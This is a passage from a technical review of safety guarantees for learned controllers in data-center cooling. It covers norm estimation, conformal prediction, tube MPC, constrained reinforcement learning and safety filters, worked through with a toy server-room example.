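L is still an assumption. Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking it from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from trials on the plant would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe. In their experiments, they computed L from the test function itself and added 10%, which no operator can do with a real plant. The row of zeros in the table therefore shows how well the rule works when L is right, but not how often engineers would get L right. Some plants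 have no finite L, for example if the temperature jumps when a second chiller switches on.

### Estimating the norm from samples

Other replies keep the norm and try to estimate it. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, compute the norm of each, and take one of the largest as B. They prove that this B is large enough with high probability, and they used the method on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. This assumption is much easier to state than a value of B, but it is no easier to check. A chiller's behavior depends on its compressor and pipes, and there is no particular reason for it to resemble the random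 functions, which are sums of bumps.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) presents a method with a firmer theoretical basis. It fits a function exactly through the values of f on a grid, computes the norm of the fit, then refines the grid and repeats. The norm of the fit rises toward the true norm. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap shrinks as a power of the grid spacing, so the method fits that power law and extrapolates to a spacing of zero. A second version aims to give an upper bound on the norm.

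The estimates are very accurate on test functions whose norm is known. Wenzel and colleagues say that the second version always gave an upper limit for these functions, but their own results include a small exception. For a sine wave with the roughest of three kernels, the estimated limit is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The error is negligible in practice, but it shows that the output is an estimate rather than a bound. They also describe the algorithms as to some extent heuristic, because the theory concerns ever finer grids and a computer has to stop refining the grid at some point.

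Their assumptions also exclude most plants. The method needs exact values of f on a dense grid, and it must be safe to evaluate f at any point. They used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. The room that Zhan and colleagues describe has 22 fans and valves, so a grid with only ten values for each would need 10²² points. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate at will. In the control example, f is the output of a slow MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor, and the aim is to replace it with a fast approximation whose error is known. The error stayed within the resulting bound at all 10,000 grid points checked.

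The kernel has to suit the function too. Because the V-shaped function |z| has a kink, its norm is infinite with the smoother kernels that Wenzel and colleagues tried, and 1.53 with the roughest. A plant that behaves differently once a valve is fully open has such kinks. Wenzel and colleagues note that when the function's norm is infinite, the norms of successive fits grow without limit, which the user can take as a warning.

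### Noise that is not Gaussian

Progress on the other half of the formula has been easier. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part due to unexplored regions, which is proportional to B, and a part due to noise. It derives noise terms for several kinds of noise, including some in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve, and noise for which only a limit on the variance is known. It also covers errors that are correlated over time, which matters for a plant because a sensor that reads high now will probably read high in five minutes. In a simulated control task, the paper's bound let the controller find a safe action in more states than an older bound did.

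Reed and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with certainty when the noise never exceeds a known size. This bound could support a worst-case guarantee, unlike the version with δ. But both papers assume a suitable kernel and a known B, so the problem that Fiedler and colleagues describe remains. With the numbers used earlier, noise contributed less than 0.5 to a β of 10.46, so better noise terms alone would have changed β very little.

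### Disagreement among neural networks

Many learned models are neural networks, which come with no σ. Engineers often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Luo and colleagues used an ensemble in their chiller plants. The predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and often diverge far from the data, so a large spread is a useful warning that the model may be inaccurate.

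The spread among an ensemble's predictions does not bound the error, because the networks can share the same mistake. Suppose five networks learn the toy room from records in which the cooling input u never exceeded 0.5 and each unit of cooling lowered the temperature by one degree. All five may predict a drop of 1.0 degree at u = 1. If the real equipment saturates and the drop is only 0.6 degrees, the spread is zero but the error is 0.4 degrees. Multiplying the spread by a safety factor does not help, because the result is still zero. Logs from a cautious PID controller make this kind of agreement likely because they contain few large inputs.

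To treat the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a bound, an engineer has to assume that the error never exceeds some known multiple of the spread. For GPs, the formula for β shows what that multiple depends on, but even there a hand-picked multiple of 2 often failed to bound the error. An ordinary ensemble has no such formula, though an engineer can compare the networks' predictions with records that were not used in training.

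### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes such a comparison systematic, and it works with any model, including an ensemble. Suppose a learned model predicts the toy room's temperature through each day. For each of 99 days not used in training, the engineer records the largest prediction error. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors is 0.4 °C. On a new day, the largest error will be at most 0.4 °C with probability at least 95%.

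Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the general rule. With N held-out runs and an allowed failure chance α, the threshold is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The only assumption is that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the errors, so it falls in the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time. The rule needs no B, no L and no limit on the noise.

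An error bound with a low chance of failure requires a lot of data. The threshold is infinite if k is larger than N, so a finite bound with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure requires at least 999 days of records, almost three years. Even then, this is only a Level II guarantee.

The 95% is also an average over all kinds of days. If one day in ten is hot, the bound could hold on 99% of mild days and only 60% of hot ones and still reach 95% overall. Most failures would then occur on days when the equipment has the least cooling to spare. The probability also averages over the possible sets of calibration days, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter version that limits the chance of such a set to δ, but for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 it needs more than 921 runs to give a finite threshold.

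### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability is hard to keep once a controller uses the bound. Suppose the 99 days came from a cautious controller that kept the toy room near 25 °C. The engineer trusts the 0.4 °C threshold and installs a new controller that runs the room at 26.5 °C, just below the limit. The fans now turn more slowly and the air mixes less well. The model has few records of such conditions, so its errors may be much larger than 0.4 °C. The calculation was correct for the old controller, but it does not apply to the new one because the new days are not exchangeable with the original 99.

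The model's error and the controller's behavior depend on each other, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, a car's plan depends on how far a pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, and the pedestrian's path depends on how the car drives. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that adding the conformal margin to a planner is enough to cause a distribution shift, since the margin changes the planner's behavior and other road users react to it. In a server room, the model's errors still depend on which states the controller brings the room into, even though the room does not react to the controller as a pedestrian does.

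Data from the new controller would give a valid threshold for that controller, but if the engineer then adjusts the margin to match that threshold, the controller changes again. The plant also has to run without a valid bound while the engineer collects the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that old calibration data cannot simply be reused after a shift, whatever caused it.

One repair gives more weight to old runs that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how much more likely each run is under the new controller than under the old one, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has limited these methods in practice, particularly when there are many variables. Reweighting also fails if the old controller never operated near the new conditions, because no old runs resemble them.

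Other methods adjust the threshold as errors come in. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one such method guarantees only the failure rate averaged over a long run, and another is proved to converge eventually, but the proof does not cover each update before then. A guarantee on a long-run average allows all the failures to occur during one heat wave.

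Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep the error bound valid through every update by changing the controller in small steps. They start with a margin known to be safe, run the controller, and compute the conformal threshold from the new data. Before the next change, they add an allowance for how much that change could increase the errors. In the toy room, the threshold might be 0.4 °C under the current controller. If the next controller changes each action by at most 0.1, and errors can grow by at most 2 °C per unit of change, the new threshold is 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 °C. They tested the method on simulated car-and-pedestrian and quadcopter problems. In the first, the allowance comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, so the engineer again has to know in advance how sharply the system can respond.

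## Robust model predictive control with a learned model

Robust MPC uses a bound on the disturbance to decide how far a plan must stay from the limit. The crudest way is to fix a list of cooling actions now and leave a margin for all the disturbance that could accumulate by the end of the list. In the toy room, the temperature can drift from the prediction by up to another 0.3 °C at each step. A plan for the next hour has 12 steps, so it would need a margin of 3.6 °C and have to end at 23.4 °C or below. Such a plan wastes a lot of cooling, because the controller will measure the temperature at every step and can correct any drift. Tube MPC accounts for these corrections when it plans.

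### The tube

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) proposed a standard form of robust model predictive control in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. Raković and Mayne (2005) refined it in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*.

The planner begins by ignoring the disturbance. It makes a nominal plan, a sequence of temperatures z and actions v that obey

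z[k+1] = z[k] − v[k]

The real room will not follow this plan exactly. The controller therefore applies the planned action plus a correction that depends on the error, e = x − z:

u[k] = v[k] + 0.5·e[k]

If the room is 0.4 °C warmer than planned, it gets 0.2 more cooling than planned. Subtracting the plan's equation from the room's equation gives

e[k+1] = 0.5·e[k] + w[k]

The planned actions have canceled out, so the error depends only on the disturbance. If the error is at most 0.6 in magnitude now, it is at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6 at the next step, so the range from −0.6 to 0.6 is a robust invariant set for the error. The tube is this range drawn around the plan, and the real temperature never leaves it.

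The planner then works with tighter limits. The room must stay at or below 3 and can be up to 0.6 warmer than the plan, so the plan must stay at or below 2.4. The correction can use up to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the cooling capacity in either direction, so v must stay between −0.7 and 0.7.

Because a plan covers only a few steps, its last state must also lie in a terminal set of states from which a simple rule can keep the nominal plan within the tighter limits forever. In the toy room, every z up to 2.4 qualifies, because v = 0 keeps z constant.

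Slower equipment needs a stricter terminal set. Suppose the cooling could rise by only 0.5 per step, and the corrections may need 0.3 of that, leaving 0.2 for the plan. A short plan could end at 2.4 with v = −0.7 and meet every limit up to that point, but the next v could be at most −0.5, which would take the plan to 2.9. The terminal set must therefore also require the last v to be at least −0.2, so that the next one can be zero.

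Mayne, Seron and Raković let the planner choose where the nominal plan starts, as long as the measured state is inside the tube. At x = 2.6, the planner without a margin chose u = −0.4, and the room could reach 3.3. A tube planner can instead start its plan at z = 2.0 and choose v = −0.4, which moves the plan to 2.4. The error is 0.6, so the controller applies u = −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the room ends up between 2.4 and 3.0. This input is the least cooling that the invariant set allows at 2.6, so the tube requires no extra cooling here.

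A stronger correction gives a narrower tube. With u = v + e, the controller would cancel the whole error at every step, leaving only the newest disturbance, so the tube would extend 0.3 to each side. But strong corrections are fragile. If the readings arrived one step late, disturbances within the bound could cause growing swings under this rule, whereas the rule with 0.5 would still keep the error within 1.0. Raković and Mayne choose the correction by an optimization that weighs how much of the allowed state and control ranges the tube uses up. They do all of this before the controller starts, so the problem left to solve at each step is only marginally harder than in ordinary MPC.

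*Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) shows, in a simulated building with uncertain forecasts, that including feedback in the plan lets the controller keep the predicted temperature closer to the lower comfort limit at the same level of safety. Without feedback, the uncertainty accumulates and the controller has to leave a larger margin. The limit in this paper has to hold only with a stated probability.

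### Recursive feasibility

A planner with hard limits can reach a state from which no plan satisfies those limits. The solver then returns no plan, and the equipment has no instruction. A controller avoids this if it is recursively feasible, meaning that whenever a valid plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next step for every disturbance in the disturbance set.

The proof builds the next plan out of the current one. At x = 2.6, a three-step plan might have the temperatures 2.0, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.4, with the actions −0.4, 0 and 0. Five minutes later, the planner can drop the first action, keep the other two, and add one more from the terminal set's rule, which is again 0. The new plan starts at z = 2.4 and stays there. It is valid for three reasons:

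- The real temperature is within 0.6 of 2.4, because the error cannot leave the tube.
- The temperatures and actions kept from the old plan already met the tighter limits.
- The added action keeps the end of the plan in the terminal set.

The same argument works at every later step, so one valid plan at the start is enough. In the worst case, the room is now at 3.0. The error is 0.6, the controller applies u = 0.3, and the room cannot get any warmer.

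The planner will usually find a plan with a lower objective value than the leftover plan, but the controller can fall back on the leftover plan if the solver doesn't finish in time. Raković and Mayne also prove stability, meaning that the plant's state converges to the tube around the target.

All of this depends on W. If a single disturbance of 0.5 follows the action u = −0.1, the room reaches 3.2. No permitted plan is within 0.6 of that temperature, so the planner has no valid plan. Yet full cooling would bring the room back below 3 in one step.

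A controller can also make each plan robust to disturbances without a proof that a feasible plan will exist at the next step. *Robust Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control with Closed-Loop Guarantees* (2024) proves this property, called recursive feasibility, for a controller that directly uses noisy data from an unknown linear plant. One earlier method provided robust constraint satisfaction and another added stability, but neither came with an analysis of recursive feasibility.

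### What a better model is worth

Most research on learning-based MPC uses data to improve the prediction model, according to *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, a review by Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues (2020). In the toy room, a learned model might predict some previously unpredicted disturbances, such as the heat from a scheduled computing job. If this halves the bound on w from 0.3 to 0.15, and the new bound still holds, the tube shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, the plan may go up to 2.7, and v may range from −0.85 to 0.85. The room can then run 0.3 °C warmer with the same guarantee, though it has less time before it overheats if the cooling stops.

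If the smaller bound is wrong and w can still be 0.3, a controller that holds the plan at 2.7 lets the error grow to 0.6 and the room reach 3.3, which is as hot as it could get under the planner with no margin. An engineer therefore has to decide whether a learned model may change the safety margin or only help choose among plans that are already safe.

### Learning kept out of the safety check

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, calculate the safety margin without using the learned model. Their controller runs the same planned actions through two models. It uses a fixed linear model with an error set W to determine which plans are safe, then a learned model, which can be a neural network or another statistical method, to choose the safe plan that best meets the control objective. The plan starts at the measured state,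 so in the toy room its margin would widen from 0.3 at the first step to 0.45, then 0.525, and on toward 0.6.

Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that the room will cool by 0.3 °C on its own. At x = 2.6, the cheapest action would then seem to be u = −0.7, which would actually take the room to 3.3 even without a disturbance. The fixed model rules out every action below −0.1, so the controller applies −0.1, as it would with a correct learned model, and the room stays within its limit. The opposite mistake would waste electricity by making the room colder than necessary, but no error in the learned model can take the room past its temperature limit.

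Aswani and colleagues tested this method on a quadrotor, a small four-propeller helicopter. They deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. They also ran the method on heating and cooling equipment at Berkeley. In a single room, it used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days. In a seven-floor building, a variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. The building controllers mainly learned the heat from people, equipment and sunlight. The building experiments show that a learned model can save a lot of energy without being part of the safety check, but they measured energy use and did not test the safety guarantee.

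The proof holds only if W contains the fixed model's error everywhere within the limits. Aswani and colleagues suggest computing W from the errors left after fitting the model, which makes it only as trustworthy as any other bound from data. For a simulated jet-engine compressor, they derived W from the known equations and added a small "subjectively-chosen" safety margin.

The other drawback is that W never shrinks, so the plan in the toy room must always stay below 2.4, however accurate the learned model becomes. Aswani and colleagues defend this with a worst-case argument. If the learned correction and the true one can each be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, they can differ by as much as 0.6, and a margin based on the learned model would have to be twice as large. This is correct when nothing is known about the learned model's accuracy, but a valid bound on its error could allow a smaller margin.

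### Learning that sets the margin

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses such a bound. The paper models the plant as a known function h plus an unknown function g and fits a Gaussian process to g. At each planned step, the controller computes a region that contains the next state with high probability. These regions are ellipsoids, which are intervals when the state is a single room temperature.

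The difficulty is that the second step starts from a region instead of a point. Koller and colleagues approximate the plant around the region's center z̄, where z stands for the state and the action together. The error of this approximation at any other z is at most

β·σ(z̄) + (M/2)·|z − z̄|² + L·|z − z̄|

The first term is the Gaussian process bound at the center. The second accounts for the curvature of h, which a linear approximation misses, and M bounds how fast the slope of h can change. The third accounts for how much g can differ from its value at the center across the region, and L is the Lipschitz constant of g.

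In a variant of the toy room, the only disturbance is an unknown heat load that depends on the temperature, such as when server fans speed up in warm air. The equation for the room is linear, so M is 0. Let β·σ be 0.1 everywhere and L be 0.2. If the initial measurement is exact, the first interval extends 0.1 to each side of the plan. Feedback halves this to 0.05, and the model adds 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the second interval extends 0.17 to each side. The intervals level off at 0.33. More data would reduce σ and let the planner go closer to the limit.

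The last region in the plan must lie inside a known safe set, where a backup controller can keep the plant indefinitely. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller follows the old one to its end, then hands over to the backup controller. The safety proof therefore does not require the solver to succeed every time. If the plant starts in the safe set, it satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the Gaussian process bound is wrong. This is a Level II guarantee, but it covers the whole life of the controller rather than each step separately.

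The test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the controller explored. Planning four steps ahead worked best. With one step, the controller could barely leave the safe set, and with five, the last region was so large that few plans were allowed. But the simulation did not meet the theorem's conditions. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative, the same substitution that Fiedler and colleagues later criticized in SafeOpt. Koller and colleagues also took the safe set from the region where the backup controller actually stabilizes the pendulum. That is possible in a simulation, but they acknowledge that such a set is difficult to find in general.

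For a cooling plant, the design by Aswani and colleagues looks like the better starting point, because forecasts of load and weather already bring savings while the margin stays fixed. The design stops working if the initial W is too wide. In the toy room with the feedback used here, correcting for a disturbance bound of 1 would take the equipment's full capacity and leave none for the planned control. An engineer who knows that little about a plant has to use learning to reduce the bound or buy larger equipment.

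### Approximations that break the proof

Engineers have run MPC with Gaussian process models on many robots. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) notes that, despite their practical success, such methods mostly lack a proof that the constraints hold. The calculations needed for such a proof are slow or give very wide tubes, so practical versions simplify them.

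One common shortcut is to use a linear approximation of the plant's dynamics and leave out the allowance for the approximation error. Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, measured the effect on a simulated car with unknown parameters. Without the allowance, the area of the tube shrank to roughly a fifth, which would let the car pass much closer to an obstacle. But under worst-case disturbances, the car was inside its tube at only 97.8% of time steps, compared with 100% when the planner included the allowance. An older adaptive method that also omits it managed 95.5% in a similar test, even though its tubes were larger. Once the car leaves its tube, the safety proof no longer applies, although the car may not hit anything.

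Another shortcut treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so the planner adds their variances instead of their sizes. In the toy room with feedback, the spread would then settle at √(0.3² / 0.75) = 0.35 instead of 0.6, and the plan could go up to 2.65. But if the model underestimates the heat by 0.3 at every step, the room reaches 3.25. This failure is realistic because a learned model tends to repeat its mistake whenever the room returns to the same conditions. Koller and colleagues do not assume independence.

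Dependence can also help if the planner handles it correctly. An unknown parameter, such as the strength of the cooling, has the same value at every step, so it cannot be at one extreme at one step and at the opposite extreme at another. Srinivasan and colleagues account for this and get a narrower tube than they would by assuming a separate worst case for each quantity.

Many practical planners soften the constraints by allowing the temperature to exceed the limit and adding a penalty to the objective for each degree above it. The MPC in *DataCenterGym* (2026), a data-center simulator, combines hard limits with such penalties. With softened constraints, the solver can always find a plan, even after a disturbance outside W. But the planner will let an aisle overheat if the penalty is less than the value of the electricity saved. Softening does no harm when it is added to a complete tube controller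 with a high enough penalty. As long as disturbances stay within W, a plan without violations then always exists, and the planner chooses it. Without the tube and the terminal set, the planner may run out of safe plans, and softening only hides this.

### The cost of keeping the proof

Dubied and colleagues note that earlier robust methods for Gaussian process models often predict regions that grow exponentially, even for stable plants. This weakness of the rigorous calculations explains why people take shortcuts. In the toy room, suppose the unknown heat gain falls by 0.6 for each extra degree, because a warmer room loses more heat through its walls. The error then shrinks quickly, since at each step feedback halves it and the walls subtract another 0.6 of its previous value. But a method given only L = 0.6 must also allow for a heat gain that rises by 0.6 per degree. It multiplies the region's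 half-width by 1.1 at every step and adds 0.1, so after an hour the region extends 2.1 °C to each side.

Dubied and colleagues use more information about the unknown function, namely the range of its slope. If the slope in the example is known to lie between −0.6 and 0, the error at least halves at every step, and the tube stays narrow. For plants with several variables, they look for a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which feedback shrinks every error at a known rate. Their controller is recursively feasible with a probability the user chooses.

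Updating the model during operation can invalidate the controller's existing plan, because a new Gaussian process bound can be wider in places than the old one. For example, the old bound might put the unknown heat between −0.3 and 0.3, and the new one between −0.1 and 0.5. If the controller simply switched to the new bound, the remainder of its previous plan might no longer be valid. It therefore keeps the older bounds too and uses only the values that all of them allow, here from −0.1 to 0.3. This is legitimate because the bounds hold jointly with the stated probability.

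The method still needs the norm bound B, which Dubied and colleagues concede is hard to set well. It also needs a contraction metric, which may not exist in the form the software searches for. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying close to the ground.

Neural network models of buildings are even harder to bound. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) uses a model that takes a history of measurements as input, and explains that tight analytical bounds are difficult to obtain for a learned model with so many variables. It instead sets its margins from the prediction errors observed over several steps, which is practical but gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a worst-case one.

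### Recent results on real machines

Among recent work, the method by Srinivasan and colleagues comes closest to combining learning, a worst-case tube and hardware. Their planner accounts for what it will learn while carrying out the plan. Suppose one unit of cooling in the toy room lowers the temperature by between 0.3 and 1.5 degrees. As in the set-membership example, one step at full cooling will narrow this range to a width of 0.6 degrees, whatever the thermometer shows. The planner can therefore use the narrower range for all later steps before anyone takes the measurement. It can also favor actions that provide more information.

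A palm-sized Crazyflie drone flew 15 times with a controller that had to estimate how strongly the motors lifted it. The controller's first estimate was 13.5, above the 12.26 measured beforehand, so the drone lost height at the start. It recovered after about half a second, as the estimate improved, and reached its goal in all 15 runs without exceeding the thrust limit. The planner typically took 8 of the 50 milliseconds available. In a simulated comparison with the same 50-millisecond limit, two older robust methods typically took about 190 and 890 milliseconds. In earlier work by Aswani and colleagues, each plan took 0.9 seconds to compute for a compressor model that advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds.

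Speed is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was, especially for a cooling plant, which acts every five minutes and so has far more time to compute than a drone. The proof is less complete. Srinivasan and colleagues mention only in a remark that a suitable terminal set would add recursive feasibility. In their largest simulation, a four-legged robot with 61 state variables, they deliberately made the model error exceed the assumed bounds. The robot completed 38 of 40 runs, compared with 24 of 40 without learning. This is good evidence that the controller tolerates some violation of its assumptions, but no theorem covers those runs.

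The hardware test in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) departs further from the theory. The paper replaces the terminal set, which is hard to compute for a robot arm, with a safe set learned by a neural network. On the real arm, joint friction interfered with feedback, so each new plan started from the previous prediction instead of the measured position. The test showed that the planner could keep up with a moving target while replanning every 10 milliseconds, but not that a valid plan would still exist after a real disturbance, because the effects of disturbances were not fed back to the planner. The neural network had also been trained for five joints, while the arm used six.

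*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests its method on a robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle while carrying 6.8 kg of weights. The method was safe in 80% of runs, compared with 30% for ordinary MPC and 40% for MPC with a filter. This is a large improvement, but an operator of physical infrastructure could not accept a 20% failure rate.

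*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calculates regions for a neural-network model and plans within them. In simulation, the method did about as well as ordinary MPC under small disturbances and much better under large ones. A safety margin makes little difference until a large disturbance arrives, so it can easily look wasteful during a long quiet period. The hardware evidence is a demonstration on one robot arm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a successful hardware run covers only the conditions tested and cannot replace an analysis of feasibility or stability.

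Researchers have so far tested these ideas in data centers mainly through simulation. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes ordinary MPC as highly sensitive when applied to AI cooling loads and worst-case planning as conservative. As a compromise, it plans against a set of possible probability distributions. Liu, Figini and Paolone (2026), in *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers*, use tube MPC with uncertainty bounds that adapt during operation. But their tube surrounds the electricity that the site draws from the grid each minute, while batteries and flexible computing jobs absorb the errors. If the power leaves that tube, the operator pays a higher bill, whereas a temperature that leaves its tube can damage servers.

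## Safety filters and safe reinforcement learning

Robust MPC guarantees safety only for the plans it computes, and a reinforcement-learning policy usually makes no plan that an engineer could check. The policy's safety has to come either from training, which does not provide a worst-case guarantee on its own, or from a component that checks each action before the equipment carries it out.

### Penalties and limits on an average

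The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every degree above the limit, as Zhan and colleagues do. Suppose that running the toy room 0.1 °C warmer saves one cent per step, and that the disturbance stays below 0.1 except in one step out of a thousand, when it reaches 0.3. A policy with a target of x = 2.7 never breaks the limit. A policy with a target of 2.9 saves two cents more per step, or $20 per thousand steps, and breaks the limit once by 0.2 °C. This second policy earns more reward unless the penalty is above $100 per degree. If the large disturbance comes only once in a million steps, the penalty has to be above $100,000 per degree, and the event may never occur in training.

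Some designers end a training run at the first violation instead. This also penalizes the policy, because it loses the rewards it would have earned later. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues conclude that neither method gives a hard guarantee at every decision.

Constrained RL adjusts the penalty automatically. A common version, the Lagrangian method, repeats the update

λ ← λ + η(Ĵ − d), kept between 0 and λmax

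where λ is the penalty per unit of violation, Ĵ is the estimated total violation under the current policy, d is the budget and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while the estimate is over budget and falls when it is under. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list such methods among the formal mechanisms for hard constraints, but that is too generous. The method limits an expected sum in which later violations count for less, not the violation at each step.

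In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested MPC and two common RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. They ran each method first with a fixed penalty for discomfort and then with comfort as a "hard" constraint. The table gives averages over three two-week tests. One kelvin-hour (K h) is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour.

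| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Energy, kWh/m² | Violation, K h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing feedback loop | Set point | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| MPC | Fixed penalty | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| SAC | Fixed penalty | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| DDPG | Fixed penalty | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| MPC | Hard constraint | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | Hard constraint | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | Hard constraint | 2.76 | 12.65 |

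Every "hard" controller broke the limits, partly because no controller could have kept them. A test can start outside the comfort range, and the house has no cooling. With a violation budget of zero, the Lagrangian penalty could therefore only rise. It reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs, so the constraint in effect became a large fixed penalty. With the smallest penalties, the best-scoring strategy was not to heat at all, which produced 2,390 K h of violation.

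### The smallest safe change

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and changes the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. In its basic form, it solves a small problem at every step:

choose u in U to minimize |u − p|, such that x − u + w is in S for every w in W

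Here p is the action the policy proposes and S is a robust invariant set. The filter makes the smallest change to p that leaves the plant in a state from which it can still stay safe. If p already does so, the filter passes it on unchanged.

In the toy room, S contains every x up to 3, so the condition is again u ≥ x − 2.7. At x = 2.9, the filter requires u to be at least 0.2. If the policy proposes −0.1, the room could reach 2.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 3.3, so the filter applies 0.2 instead and the room reaches at most 3.0. If the policy proposes 0.4, the filter leaves it unchanged.

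Safety filters are attractive for learned control mainly because their safety proof does not depend on how the policy works. An engineer can therefore retrain the policy, or replace it with a human operator, without redoing the proof.

Now suppose the real disturbance reaches 0.5, which is outside W. The room goes from 2.9 to 2.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.2, which is 0.2 °C over the limit. At 3.2 the filter requires u ≥ 0.5, which the equipment can deliver. If the disturbance returns to its normal range, the room is back at 3.0 or below after one step. If it stays at 0.5, the room stays at 3.2. In general, a disturbance of up to 1.0 causes an overshoot no larger than the amount by which it exceeds 0.3, because the equipment has enough cooling capacity to cancel the overshoot that has already accumulated.

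A loss of cooling capacity leaves the filter unable to correct errors. If a chiller trips and the most that the remaining equipment can provide is u = −0.5, the filter still requires 0.2 at x = 2.9, which the equipment cannot deliver. The room warms by half a degree per step even with no disturbance, and after an hour it is at 32.9 °C. In the first overshoot, the next action removes the error, but here the error grows with each step.

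Hsu and colleagues show that filters with very different mathematics share the same parts. A fallback policy provides a safe way to continue, a monitor checks whether the proposed action would keep that fallback available, and an intervention rule changes the action if it would not. The fallback may never run. The filter only has to keep it available, and if it is available at the start, it stays available at every later step. The three main constructions differ in how they find the safe continuation.

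### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game in which the controller picks u and an opponent then picks the worst w. It needs a margin function g that is negative in forbidden states. For the toy room this can be g(x) = 3 − x. Starting from V = g at the last step, a computer works backward through

V[k](x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V[k+1](x − u + w) }

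When the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin the room will ever have under the best control and the worst disturbance. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

For the toy room, V(x) = 3 − x, since full cooling can offset any disturbance in W. With disturbances of up to 1.2, which no controller can withstand forever, V eventually drops below zero for every x. The calculation is more useful when the answer is less obvious, as when slow equipment lets the room's cooling rise by only 0.3 per step. From x = 2.5 and u = −1, the worst disturbance then takes the room through 3.5, 4.2 and 4.6 to a peak of 4.7 before the cooling offsets the disturbance. The value of that starting state is −1.7, although the room is within its limit at that point.

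The classic filter built on V allows an action if V stays at or above zero for every w. Otherwise, it switches to the action that maximizes the future margin, which in the original toy room is full cooling. At x = 2.9, the filter would replace −0.1 with 1 rather than 0.2. The room would drop to around 1.9, the policy would let it warm again, and the equipment would swing back and forth. Hsu and colleagues describe this chattering as a known problem of switching filters.

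The larger problem is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. The server-floor model that Lazic and colleagues fitted far exceeds this limit because it uses the last five readings of many sensors. Neural networks can approximate V for larger plants, but filters built on these approximations have no safety guarantee.

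### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h describes a safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time, where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes, h must satisfy

sup over u in U of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), for every x in the safe set

The left side is the best rate of change of h that any available action can achieve. The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing, so at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, some action must keep h from falling. Further inside the set, h may fall, and the larger h is, the faster it may fall. The filter allows only actions that meet this limit and picks the one closest to the proposed action. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, finding that action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

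A version for five-minute steps shows the effect. Let h(x) = 3 − x, and require that h lose at most a fraction γ of its value in one step, even under the worst disturbance. This gives

u ≥ 0.3 − γ(3 − x)

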